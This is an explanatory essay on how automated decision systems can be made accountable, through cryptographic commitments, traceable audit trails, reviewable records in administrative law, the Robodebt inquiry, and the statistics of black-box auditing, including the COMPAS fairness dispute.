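It is possible to prove something about a secret without revealing it. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man doubts that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If the friend couldn't tell the balls apart, she would guess right half the time, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, though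 he still doesn't know which one is red. Mathematical proofs about software likewise convince a verifier without revealing the secret.

The third step matters because, with commitments alone, an agency could seal gibberish in the envelope or lose the key. A court would discover this only when it asked to see the contents, and could then do little except punish the agency and assume the worst. The proof lets the public check from the start that the envelope contains a working rule that produces the committed result.

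Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and stress that designers have to build them in from the start. If the agency had published nothing in June, for example, the claimant's lawyer could not demand such a proof in October.

### The visa lottery

Their worked example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries with relatively few immigrants in the United States. The department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth and puts each region's list in random order. It then takes people from the top of each list, up to a number set by a formula, and screens them for eligibility.

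Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. This suspicion can expose winners to reprisals at home from people who believe they won by secretly helping American agencies. Programming errors and lax management also led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

Publishing the software would not prove that the draw was fair. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so every run gives a different order and nobody can repeat the original draw. An official could run it a thousand times and keep the result that put their preferred names at the top. Applicants also don't want the department to publish their details, or even the fact that they applied.

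In the redesign, the software calculates the random order from one seed, so anyone with the seed and the inputs can repeat the draw. The seed combines random data from a public ceremony, a value that the department published before applications opened, and something unique to each entry. Because the department fixes its value first, it can't adjust that value to suit the outcome. Well before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It also commits to the application data. After the draw, it proves in zero knowledge that this software, applied to this data, gives the announced winners. An oversight body checks that the source code follows the statute.

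The department could still cheat in one way, by adding invented applicants and, if one of them wins, giving the place to anyone it likes. The proof would still be valid because the software did process the committed entries correctly. Kroll and colleagues admit this in a footnote, where they call the problem "technically nontrivial" and point to research on secure voting, which has methods for showing that nobody has added extra votes.

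### A consistent rule can still be unfair

These proofs establish procedural regularity, meaning that the agency decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. They would rule out a manager quietly raising the scores of people he dislikes, and they would have exposed the change of cut-off in August. But Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. A rule that adds twenty points to every claim from one poor district would pass if the agency committed to it beforehand and applied it to everyone.

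The proof also does not establish that the inputs are true. A commitment binds the agency to the address history it used, including the clerk's correction that looked like a second move. If HMRC had committed to its rule and its faulty data before the child benefit crackdown, it could have produced a valid proof even for families who had never left the country.

The method can also cover some substantive standards. An agency could prove that its rule ignores gender, or that a claimant's score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. Someone still has to choose the property and define it precisely enough for a program to check. Leaving out gender also does little if the rule relies on other facts closely correlated with it. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the rule is learned from data instead of written by a programmer. A commitment can fix the finished model, but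 proving how the vendor trained it is a separate problem.

Many legal standards cannot be written as rules in advance. Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* gives the example of whether a person's consent was "informed", which requires interpretation in each case. An overseer then needs records to judge the case afterwards, and proofs can at most help to show that the records are the original ones.

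### Following a post through X's code

The social media platform X offers an unusual test of how well real systems support this kind of tracing, because it has published much of the code that chooses what its users see. Researchers rarely get to read such code, and only one of the 176 algorithm-auditing studies in a 2025 review had inspected source code directly. In a November 2026 paper, Bekavac and Mayer traced X's published code to see how far it could be followed.

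The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. They therefore began with the finished timeline on a user's screen and worked backwards. First they listed the components that X describes as live or recently changed. They found each one in the code, checked that the current product still reaches it, and followed every signal it uses to its source. Where the trail left the published code, they recorded a dead end. They also sorted the components into four classes:

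| Class | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | How far X marks down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III | That the code calls another service, and what comes back | The model that predicts likes and replies |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

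When X considers showing a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark to someone who doesn't follow that user, the code first checks the reply's age, using a rule anyone can read. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as the chance that the viewer will like the post. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The release sets all 30 of its weights to zero, which would give every post the same score, and the real values are kept elsewhere. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56 per cent of it. X may use other numbers in practice.

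Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, and attempts to trace the most important decisions tend to end at one of them. An auditor can see that the ranking model uses the paid checkmark, but not whether the checkmark raises a post's score. The code contains filters for posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, but no definition of spam. It also lists the kinds of engagement the system predicts, without showing which ones the system rewards.

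Bekavac and Mayer had to check whether the current product still uses each piece of code. The 2023 release multiplied the scores of accounts with the blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts had disappeared or sat in code that no longer runs. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in such unused code, which they would otherwise have counted as dead ends. Publishing more code can therefore make a trace worse if nobody marks which parts are still in use.

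X stores one Grok label for each post and bases its decisions on it, but an auditor who runs the same model on the same post may get a different label. Even if X published Grok's instructions and weights, nobody could reliably recreate the original label. The auditor would need the stored output, so a full trace includes the result of each case as well as the model and instructions that produced it.

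The study covers the published code, and X may run different code. In 2023 Elon Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. X also published a rewritten repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. The dead ends are therefore more useful as a list of things to request than as a description of X today. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can ask large platforms for non-public data, and they now know to ask for the 30 weights by name.

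### Audit trails for language models

To avoid such dead ends, an organisation would have to start recording early. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that AI systems lacked traceable logs of their design, development and operation, and cited aircraft flight recorders as a precedent. Ojewale and colleagues have since set out in detail what such a log should contain for large language models, the type of model behind chatbots.

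A hypothetical example shows why traceability is needed. A bank's chatbot answers questions about mortgages, and a customer follows its advice but later learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit his income. To find out what happened, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which standing instructions it was following, how the bank had configured it, who approved that configuration and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across development tools, settings files and email threads.

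Language models make tracing harder because their behaviour can change while the model itself stays the same. Someone at the bank might edit the instructions, replace the documents the chatbot searches, or loosen a safety filter. Ojewale and colleagues would give each of these components a version number and record who changed it and when.

Their audit trail is a time-stamped, searchable record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. It runs from the choice of training data to the monitoring of the live system, and it includes approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, alongside technical events. This is the main advance on ordinary developer tools, because an auditor can see that a model changed on 20 August, who approved the change, and why. The trail also has to handle gaps, because no single company controls a language model's whole lifecycle. The bank would record the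 exact model it bought and any documents the supplier provided, and link its own entries to the supplier's through shared identifiers.

Ojewale and colleagues have written an open-source software library to show that this recording is feasible with modest overhead. The library is evidence that the recording can work, but not that a bank would fill in the reasons honestly or that a supplier would share its half of the trail, because those depend on incentives.

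### From a complete trace to a justified decision

Azarang, an independent researcher, argues that even a complete and accurate trail could fail to show that anyone had good grounds for putting the system into use. He separates three levels. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, and traceability concerns how things relate to each other. Justifiability, which he says is the only one of the three that "can return *no*", concerns whether the evidence available at the time entitled someone to take the next step.

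He starts with a software project whose automatic tests could block a release. The tests passed and the release went ahead. But the field identifying the system under test was empty in all fourteen records of the test evidence, so none of them could establish that the tests were run on the system the project released.

Azarang sets four conditions for moving an AI system from testing into use. The software that goes live must be the software that the testers examined. Everything else that shapes its behaviour must match too, including the model version, instructions, tools and relevant settings. The test results must come from that same combination. The approval must cover that combination, come from someone entitled to give it, and come after the evidence. The benefit agency fails the second and third conditions. Its trace correctly records a test of version 1.2 in April and the arrival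 of version 1.3 in August, which together show that the agency had no test results for the model it was using in September.

Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 that deliver software and 27 that run models and AI agents, to see whether organisations could check such conditions from the records their tools already keep. By default, none of the 47 platforms records a fingerprint computed from the full combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms assign version numbers that cannot be changed afterwards, but a version number is only a label. On one platform, a team can change which model answers requests while the recorded version stays the same.

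The survey covers documentation, so it can't rule out that companies build better records for themselves. Two separate rounds of grading agreed on 43 of the 47 platforms for this question, and at most one round found a fingerprint by default on each of the other four. Azarang also expects the result to become outdated because the platforms keep changing.

His conditions are deliberately formal. They require an approval to come after the evidence, but they don't require the person who approved to have read any of it. An agency could meet all four conditions with a model that is bad at finding fraud if its standard for passing the test was low enough.

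They also do not cover the decision about a particular claimant. If the agency had tested version 1.3 properly and the woman really had moved twice, the trace of her case would contain no errors. Someone would still have to decide whether a score of 83 justified stopping her payments before anyone had spoken to her.

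## Reviewability: recording a whole decision process so that it can be judged

Suppose the claimant takes her case to court. The judge will want to know how the model produced a score of 83, but also whether the agency had the power to stop her payments, who made the decision, and what that person knew at the time. A decision process is reviewable if the organisation has recorded its human and technical steps well enough for a court, regulator or other body to judge it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops the idea from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions.

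### Judging a decision by how officials reached it

English judges already review decisions by people whose minds they cannot inspect, sometimes on matters of life and death. In a judicial review, the court mostly asks whether an official made the decision properly, not whether it was right. A judge may uphold a refusal while privately thinking that the claimant deserved the money, or strike down a sensible refusal because the official ignored evidence. If the refusal is struck down, the agency usually has to decide again, and may lawfully reach the same decision.

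Cobbe and colleagues list some of the principles that judges apply. The official responsible for a decision may take advice, but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. They must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on incorrect facts, and must avoid even the appearance of bias. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. Judges seldom overturn a decision because of its stated reasons, unless these are inadequate, but the reasons can help them see how the official approached the case.

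The main advantage of this approach is that judges can mostly apply the same principles to a model without understanding its calculations. To decide whether the fraud model relied on irrelevant information, a judge could look at which factors the vendor chose, what data it trained the model on, what the agency entered about this claimant, and what the caseworker saw on the screen. This works less well when a model can infer information it was not given, such as nationality from a postcode, because the judge would also need test results for different groups.

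Cobbe and colleagues take from public law only its view of a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and continues into the consequences. They don't want to hold private companies to public law's standards, so a bank could make its lending reviewable and a regulator could judge the records against consumer credit law.

### Twelve steps and one stopped claim

The framework divides an automated decision process into four stages and twelve steps. Earlier descriptions of machine learning as a process mostly covered the model, from collecting data to putting it into use. Cobbe and colleagues add a commissioning stage before this and an investigation stage after it, because people make important decisions there too. In the benefit case, a court could use records from every step:

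| Stage | Step | Record a court could use | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition | Minutes on what the council wanted the model for | The council |
| Commissioning | Impact assessment | The forecast of harm to claimants, and the agency's response | The agency |
| Commissioning | Procurement | The contract, with any duty on the vendor to supply information | The agency and the vendor |
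| Model building | Data collection | Where the past cases came from and who labelled them | The vendor |
| Model building | Pre-processing | Why a change of address became a factor | The vendor |
| Model building | Training | The methods and settings the developers tried and rejected | The vendor |
| Model building | Testing | Error rates by group, and the definition of fairness | The vendor, and the agency for its own tests |
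| Decision-making | Deployment | Staff training and instructions, and changes to the cut-off | The agency |
| Decision-making | Use | The claim data, the score, and what the caseworker read and wrote | The agency |
| Decision-making | Consequences | The letter to the claimant, and any other department that acted on the flag | The agency |
| Investigation | Audit | Earlier findings and what the agency did about them | The agency and its auditors |
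| Investigation | Disclosure | What the agency released, to whom and when | The agency |

At the commissioning stage, the judge would ask what the council had authorised. The council had bought the model to choose claims for checking, so if the agency stopped payments before any check, the judge may find the minutes more useful than the code. Managers make most of the decisions at this stage, and their board papers and consultants' reports count as records of the system. The contract may determine whether the court can easily get anything from the vendor. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because an outside company had supplied the system and its workings were protected intellectual property.

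When developers build a model, they can make policy without noticing. School data often uses grades as a proxy for a student's success, and the vendor of the fraud model used stopped payments as a proxy for fraud. A good record would show who chose the proxy, which alternatives they rejected, and whether a manager approved it. It should cover the choice of a fairness measure in the same way. The developers of COMPAS answered ProPublica's criticism by pointing out that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, a score like this cannot meet that definition of fairness and also produce equal false alarm rates for both groups, so somebody has to choose between them.

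The claimant's best arguments probably come from the decision-making stage. The agency relied on a wrong fact when it counted a clerk's correction as a house move. If the caseworker stopped her payments only because the score was above the cut-off, her lawyer could also argue that the caseworker had handed the decision to the software. The manager lowered the cut-off because the fraud team had time to spare, which is a fair reason to check more claims but a poor reason to stop more payments.

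Cobbe and colleagues insist that records at this stage must show what staff actually did, because daily practice often departs from written procedure. A manual requiring caseworkers to read every file is weak evidence that they read a particular file if the logs show it was open for nine seconds.

Records from the investigation stage could show what the agency already knew. If an internal audit in July had found that address corrections were raising scores, the stopped payment in September would look much worse. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to record why they carried out each audit, what it found, what they did next, and who has seen the data. They also note that many organisations seem ill-prepared to disclose records when the law requires it.

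The agency holds most of what the claimant needs to challenge the decision about her, so her lawyer can start without the vendor, provided the agency kept its records. The vendor's records matter more to a charity that wants to show that the model discriminates.

### Why records are missing or useless

Organisations fail to keep or share useful records for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Cobbe and colleagues start from three known kinds of opacity. Opacity is intentional when a company conceals its system for commercial reasons. It is illiterate when the reader lacks the technical knowledge to understand the system. It is intrinsic when even specialists cannot explain the model's mathematics in terms that match human reasoning.

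Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible don't think to record something. The agency's habit of stopping payments first and checking later might have started this way, with one busy team finding it quicker and telling new colleagues, but nobody writing it down. A judge can order a vendor to open its files, but that doesn't help if the record was never made. They suspect that research on explaining models has made this worse by drawing attention away from the organisation around the model.

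Two further kinds of opacity come from releasing too much information or releasing it badly. An agency that sends a court 40,000 pages of server logs to hide one embarrassing email creates strategic opacity. If it sends the same pages because nobody considered what a judge could use, the opacity is inadvertent, but the judge has the same difficulty using them.

Cobbe and colleagues propose four tests to avoid recording too little or too much. A record should be accurate, relevant to the people who may demand an account, proportionate to the detail they need, and comprehensible to them. "Accurate" here means complete and representative as well as correct, because a partial record can lead people to blame the wrong party. The history of the cut-off would pass if it included the August change and gave the reason in plain words. It would not be accurate if it listed only the current value, or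 comprehensible if it consisted of raw configuration files.

### How it differs from traceability and explanation

Reviewable and traceable processes share many records, especially if traceability includes a system's purpose, as it does for Kroll. Williams and colleagues treat traceability as the record-keeping that supplies evidence for other concepts, including explanation. But someone tracing a result works back from the behaviour through its causes and can easily miss an omission. For example, nobody telephoned the claimant before stopping her payments, and a trace could run from her letter to the training data, with every link in place, without showing this. A reviewer would notice the missing call because they start from the steps that a proper process should contain.

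Traceability also pushes organisations towards recording everything, since one missing link can break the chain. Reviewability requires them to choose what to record based on the forum. A regulator might want error rates for the whole caseload, while a court deciding who is liable might want to know who approved the August update. A judge probably can't use either set of records in raw form, though an engineer may be able to.

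An explanation of a single output covers much less. The agency could truthfully tell the claimant that her score was high because she had changed address twice. This would help her spot the mistake about her flat, but she would not learn that a manager had lowered the cut-off, or whether anyone had read her file. Cobbe and colleagues also object that explanations put the burden of understanding and challenging a model on the person affected, who usually had no choice about dealing with it.

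Some explanations are broader than this. Williams and colleagues discuss guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six types of explanation, including who is responsible for a system and what its operator did to make it fair. They also quote an English judge, Stephen Sedley, who observed that reasons may alert a person to "a justiciable flaw", meaning one a court can act on. An explanation may therefore lead the claimant to a lawyer, who then needs the records to prove her case.

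Writers disagree about whether reviewability includes auditing or the other way round. Cobbe and colleagues treat an audit as one of the twelve steps and say that a court can review it, including whether the agency ignored its findings. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability.

An audit needs a criterion, so an agency that keeps records only to support audits against predefined standards may leave out whatever those standards don't cover. Judges apply looser standards, such as relevance, and decide in each case what those standards require. Under a contract that provides for "auditability", the agency might be able to test the model against a fairness limit but have no right to see the vendor's notes on its choice of training data. It is safer to treat audits as one use of a reviewable record and to include both the right to test and the right to see such notes in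 the contract.

### What the records of Robodebt revealed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much records from the commissioning stage can matter. The Department of Human Services used software to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software spread a person's annual income from tax data evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. Unless they could show otherwise, the department demanded money back. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

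Anyone with a calculator could check this formula, but it was much harder to establish what officials had known about its legality. That task fell to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel people to produce documents. Direct evidence was so scarce that the Commission had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other papers. The Commission counted more than 958,000 documents handed over by the government.

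LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, a partner department, that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation". But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people, and its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had deliberately misled the department by telling its staff that the scheme would not use averaging.

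Ministers did not catch the omission. The social services portfolio alone had 51 proposals in that budget round, and ministers worked mainly from summaries. To find out whether a proposal needed a change in the law, they relied on a checklist that department heads had signed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees government agencies, investigated the scheme in early 2017 and asked for documents, including legal advice. The department withheld some of them, as the Ombudsman later complained in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials eventually handed over the 2014 advice, along with newer, more favourable advice. According to the Royal Commission, they also falsely said that the older advice concerned a different proposal, and withheld the lawyers' instructions, which would have shown that this was untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official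 had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people, including the former minister, and found too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

According to the anti-corruption commission, the Ombudsman's report of April 2017 concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The Royal Commission criticised the acting Ombudsman for leaving out draft text on the scheme's legality. The scheme resumed after the report and continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

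Tracing someone's debt would have shown that it came from a division by 26. Only the legal advice and related papers showed that officials had been warned. These documents had existed all along, but the public could not see some of the most important ones. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Commissioner Holmes’ Revolution?*, the government had refused to release a February 2015 minute that became central to the inquiry, saying it was a Cabinet document.

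Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations amount to rules for reviewability. Under them, departments would attach legal advice to budget proposals, record the assumptions behind the proposals, and document any decision to leave legal advice in draft. The Ombudsman would keep a log of its communications with a department under investigation. By February 2026 the government said it had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman. The inquiry also urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) still called for one in March.

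Robodebt is a single case, and it led to an inquiry because it went so badly wrong. It shows that records can expose a failure, but they did not prevent this one, even though the legal warning was on file before the scheme began.

### Good procedure and bad decisions

An agency could follow every step, keep excellent records and still take money from someone who needed it. American legal history gives this objection some force. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how judges turned to procedure because they lacked the expertise to assess the railway rates set by an expert commission. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on checking whether the commission had enough evidence on record and had followed fair procedures. Courts could then make sure that an agency gave reasons, but not that the reasons were good.

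Procedure does catch some bad decisions. If the caseworker had asked the claimant about her two moves, she would have said there was only one. Williams and colleagues add that lawyers value fair procedures for their own sake, because consulting people before deciding about them treats them as persons and not things. A claimant might reasonably resent losing her money without a phone call even if the agency was right.

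The records also have uses outside court. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to log the effects of their decisions and to review past decisions for discrimination and other problems. An audit office could use the same logs to ask whether the fraud checks catch enough fraud to justify the harm they do. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a successful defence in court as proof that a system works well, but it is a weak argument against keeping the records.

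### The cost of keeping records

Records take time to make, and fear of judicial review can make them longer. Caputo gives the example of a recent American standard for fine particles in the air. Changing one number in it took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the explanation ran to 200 pages, although the law asks for a "concise general statement". Power's warning that paperwork can displace the work applies here too.

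Cobbe and colleagues reply that organisations should record selectively, but this requires someone to guess in advance what a court will want. Robodebt suggests that some of this can be predicted. Any sensible list would include the legal advice, the minute to the minister and the Cabinet proposal, and with a well-kept file of them the inquiry might have needed fewer than its 958,000 documents. But much of the evidence was also in emails, which few agencies would think of as part of a decision system.

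Detailed records can also harm the people they describe. A benefit file may reveal an illness or a new partner, and police or immigration officers may want to see it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, access controls and a log of everyone who opens the records. These measures make leaks and snooping less likely, but a court order or a change in the law could still open the files to another agency. The only sure protection is not to collect the information, but then a reviewer may not have it either.

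Caputo thinks AI could help courts and legislators handle a huge record by letting them ask questions about it in ordinary language. He also warns that language models can cite evidence that isn't in the record, so someone has to check their citations against it.

### When the documents are false

In the Robodebt case, ministers had a signed checklist and the Ombudsman had the 2014 legal advice, but neither could tell from the document alone that officials had omitted or misdescribed something. Caputo sees the same problem with AI, where a court can confirm that an agency produced its documents and followed the prescribed steps, but not that the documents are accurate or the steps adequate. Cobbe and colleagues say that organisations need ways to verify the "integrity and veracity" of their records, but largely leave these to future research.

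Caputo designed his three-part remedy for American federal agencies. The first part is a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would have to add to its official record when it adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The Dossier would cover the model's role, training data, test results, changes and responsible officials, with more detail for systems that can do more harm. It would also state what the vendor refuses to disclose and whether staff ever use their discretion to overrule the model. People could challenge a decision in court by pointing to defects in the Dossier.

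The second part would require the agency to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects if a new version substantially changes who gets approved, which factors drive the results or how different groups fare. The benefit agency's switch to version 1.3, which raised this claimant's score, might qualify. If the switch raised many other claimants' scores too, the agency had in effect changed its rule without telling anyone.

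Caputo calls the third part "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system to a set standard and independent auditors had verified this. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. The auditors would be units inside each agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (which audits the federal government for Congress), and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. Caputo concedes that internal units may share their colleagues' blind spots and that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

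He answers the complaint that this adds more procedure by arguing that one audit can serve thousands of decisions, so oversight should become cheaper relative to the work it covers. He accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models. Nobody has yet tried the proposal at scale.

The proposal would both help and hurt the claimant. Auditors could compare the agency's account of version 1.3 with the model itself, which a judge could not do. But once they had approved the system, she would need an expert to find the flaw they had missed. The presumption covers only the technical side, so she could still argue that the agency had her address history wrong and that nobody had read her file.

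Technical audits would also have done little about the central deception in Robodebt, because the software averaged incomes as its designers intended and the false statements were about the law and the department's plans. The anti-corruption commission suggests attaching a written opinion from a competent independent lawyer to any such proposal before ministers see it. It says that if officials had sought such advice in 2015, the scheme would very likely not have been approved without a change in the law, if at all.

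## What testing from outside can show about behaviour

In the benefit case, the charity suspects that the fraud model flags some groups of claimants more often than others, whatever the vendor intended. Legal advice might have stopped Robodebt, but it could not settle this question. With black-box access, the charity can investigate by sending claims through the model and counting the flags in each group. It doesn't need the agency's emails or the vendor's training files. The result is an estimate that holds for claims like those the charity tested.

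### Measuring a gap between two groups

The demographic parity gap is a common measure of unequal treatment. It is the share of one group that a system selects minus the share of the other. If a system flags 9 per cent of disabled claimants and 4 per cent of other claimants, the gap is 5 percentage points. The measure does not account for whether the flags were correct.

Suppose the charity wants to compare how often the model ranks claims from disabled claimants and from others in the riskier half of the caseload. It draws 200 claims at random from each group. The model puts 108 of the disabled claimants' claims (54 per cent) and 96 of the others (48 per cent) in the riskier half, so the measured gap is 6 percentage points.

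Another random draw would have given a different figure, even if the model always gives the same claim the same score. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error. If the true rate in a group is *p* and the charity tests *n* claims from that group, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* near one half and *n* = 200, that is about 0.25/200, or 0.00125. The variance of the gap between two separate samples is the sum of their variances, 0.0025, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.05.

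In about 95 of every 100 such audits, the measured gap falls within two standard errors of the true one. The true gap therefore probably lies between −0.04 and 0.16, so the model may treat the two groups alike, or it may rank disabled claimants as risky far more often.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims, and reducing it to 0.01 either way would take 20,000 claims per group. Testing the agency's own criterion, that the model may flag disabled claimants at most 1.2 times as often as others, also requires large samples. If the model flags 5 per cent of other claimants, the limit for disabled claimants is 6 per cent, a gap of 0.01. With 200 claims per group, a model at that limit would flag about 12 disabled claimants and about 10 others. Even with 4,000 claims per group, the margin of error would be about as large as the gap.

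The agency could avoid sampling by running every claim from last year through the model. It would then know last year's gap exactly, but would still have to assume that next year's claimants will resemble last year's.

How the auditor chooses claims matters as much as how many it tests. If the charity tests only the claims of people who came to it for help, it learns how the model treats those people, who may have come because something had already gone wrong. A larger sample chosen the same way would make that result more precise, but it would not show how the model treats claimants in general.

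### Failures too rare to show up

Many audits look for something that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot revealing one customer's details to another. Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. A failure rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, so 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

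For a system that people use a billion times, the bound remains uncomfortable even after a great deal of testing:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the auditor cannot tell from a test run with no failures alone. A company that reports "no failures in 3,000 tests" has not ruled out a million failures when the system is widely used.

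The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one question provides much less evidence than testing 3,000 different questions. Some real users may be trying to cause a failure, and they will not choose their questions at random. If the developer releases a new version, trials of the old one arguably no longer count.

Auditors can find rare failures faster by choosing tests likely to cause them, such as the kinds of question that made earlier models fail. Ten failures in a thousand tests chosen this way show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. If the criterion is that "the chatbot never reveals customer details", one failure shows that the chatbot doesn't meet it, but no practical number of clean tests can show that it does.

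### The COMPAS dispute

A larger sample would not have settled the best-known dispute in algorithm auditing. In 2016 ProPublica tested whether the COMPAS reoffending score was biased against certain groups (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It found the unequal false alarm rates described earlier. It also found that the opposite error was unequal, since Black defendants who reoffended were much less likely than white ones to have received a low score.

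Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, then analysed the same data using a different criterion, predictive parity, which requires that a high score be right equally often for each group. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores were racially biased.

Invented figures show how both sides could do their sums correctly. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, and suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B go on to reoffend:

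| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high risk and did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 10% |

The score is fair by Northpointe's criterion, because a high-risk rating is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But it is badly unfair by ProPublica's, because people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as people in group B who will not reoffend. Its demographic parity gap is 0.30, since it rates half of one group and a fifth of the other as high risk.

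The conflict arises because the two groups reoffend at different rates. Group A has a higher proportion of reoffenders, so if high ratings are correct equally often in both groups, a larger share of group A receives high ratings, including wrong ones. Group A also has proportionally fewer non-reoffenders, so its false alarm rate is higher. The developer could raise the cut-off for group A until the false alarm rates matched, but a high rating would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as a score that makes no mistakes.

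The two criteria matter to different people. A judge reading a risk score wants to know how often a high rating is right, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high rating anyway. In the benefit case, the fraud team wants the first figure and an honest claimant wants the second. An auditor can report both. Before the council sees the results and learns which choice would let the model pass, it should decide which figure the agency must equalise across groups.

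### Inputs that nobody tested

Joshua Kroll and his co-authors proposed their scheme for committing to a rule in advance, discussed under traceability, partly because they thought testing a finished program was a weak way to learn what it does.

An auditor can try only a small share of the possible inputs. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions can be answered in more than a billion ways, and a real benefit claim contains far more information. A program may also treat an untested claim quite differently from a tested one that is almost identical. The extreme case is a back door, a hidden change that makes a program misbehave only on special inputs known to an attacker. Back doors went unnoticed for years in security products that experts had examined closely, including network devices made by Juniper.

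Secondly, a difference in outputs does not show what caused it. The claimant's score was 83 with two changes of address and 64 with one. A programmer may have written a special rule for people who move twice, the two versions of her claim may fall into different categories that make sense for other reasons, or the model may be too sensitive to small changes. An auditor who sees only the scores cannot easily tell which. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment by Amit Datta and others, which showed that changing a user's gender changed the adverts the user saw, including adverts for high-paying jobs. The experimenters could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold beyond their data.

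Kroll and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result about properties of what programs do. Roughly, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

The argument depends on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program ever flags a claim. For any program, we could write a second one that runs the first and flags a claim only once the first has finished. By checking the second program, the checker could tell whether the first finishes. It could do this for every program, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

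It may still be possible to establish a property of a particular program, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Kroll and colleagues say that testing can be very useful for restricted kinds of program, especially ones that developers have designed to make testing easy. For example, if the agency's published points table contains ten yes-or-no questions, an auditor can quickly test all 1,024 combinations of answers.

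The fraud model has too many possible inputs to test in practice, but the theorem isn't really the obstacle here either. A neural network of fixed size that processes a form of limited length always finishes, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle somebody could try them all.

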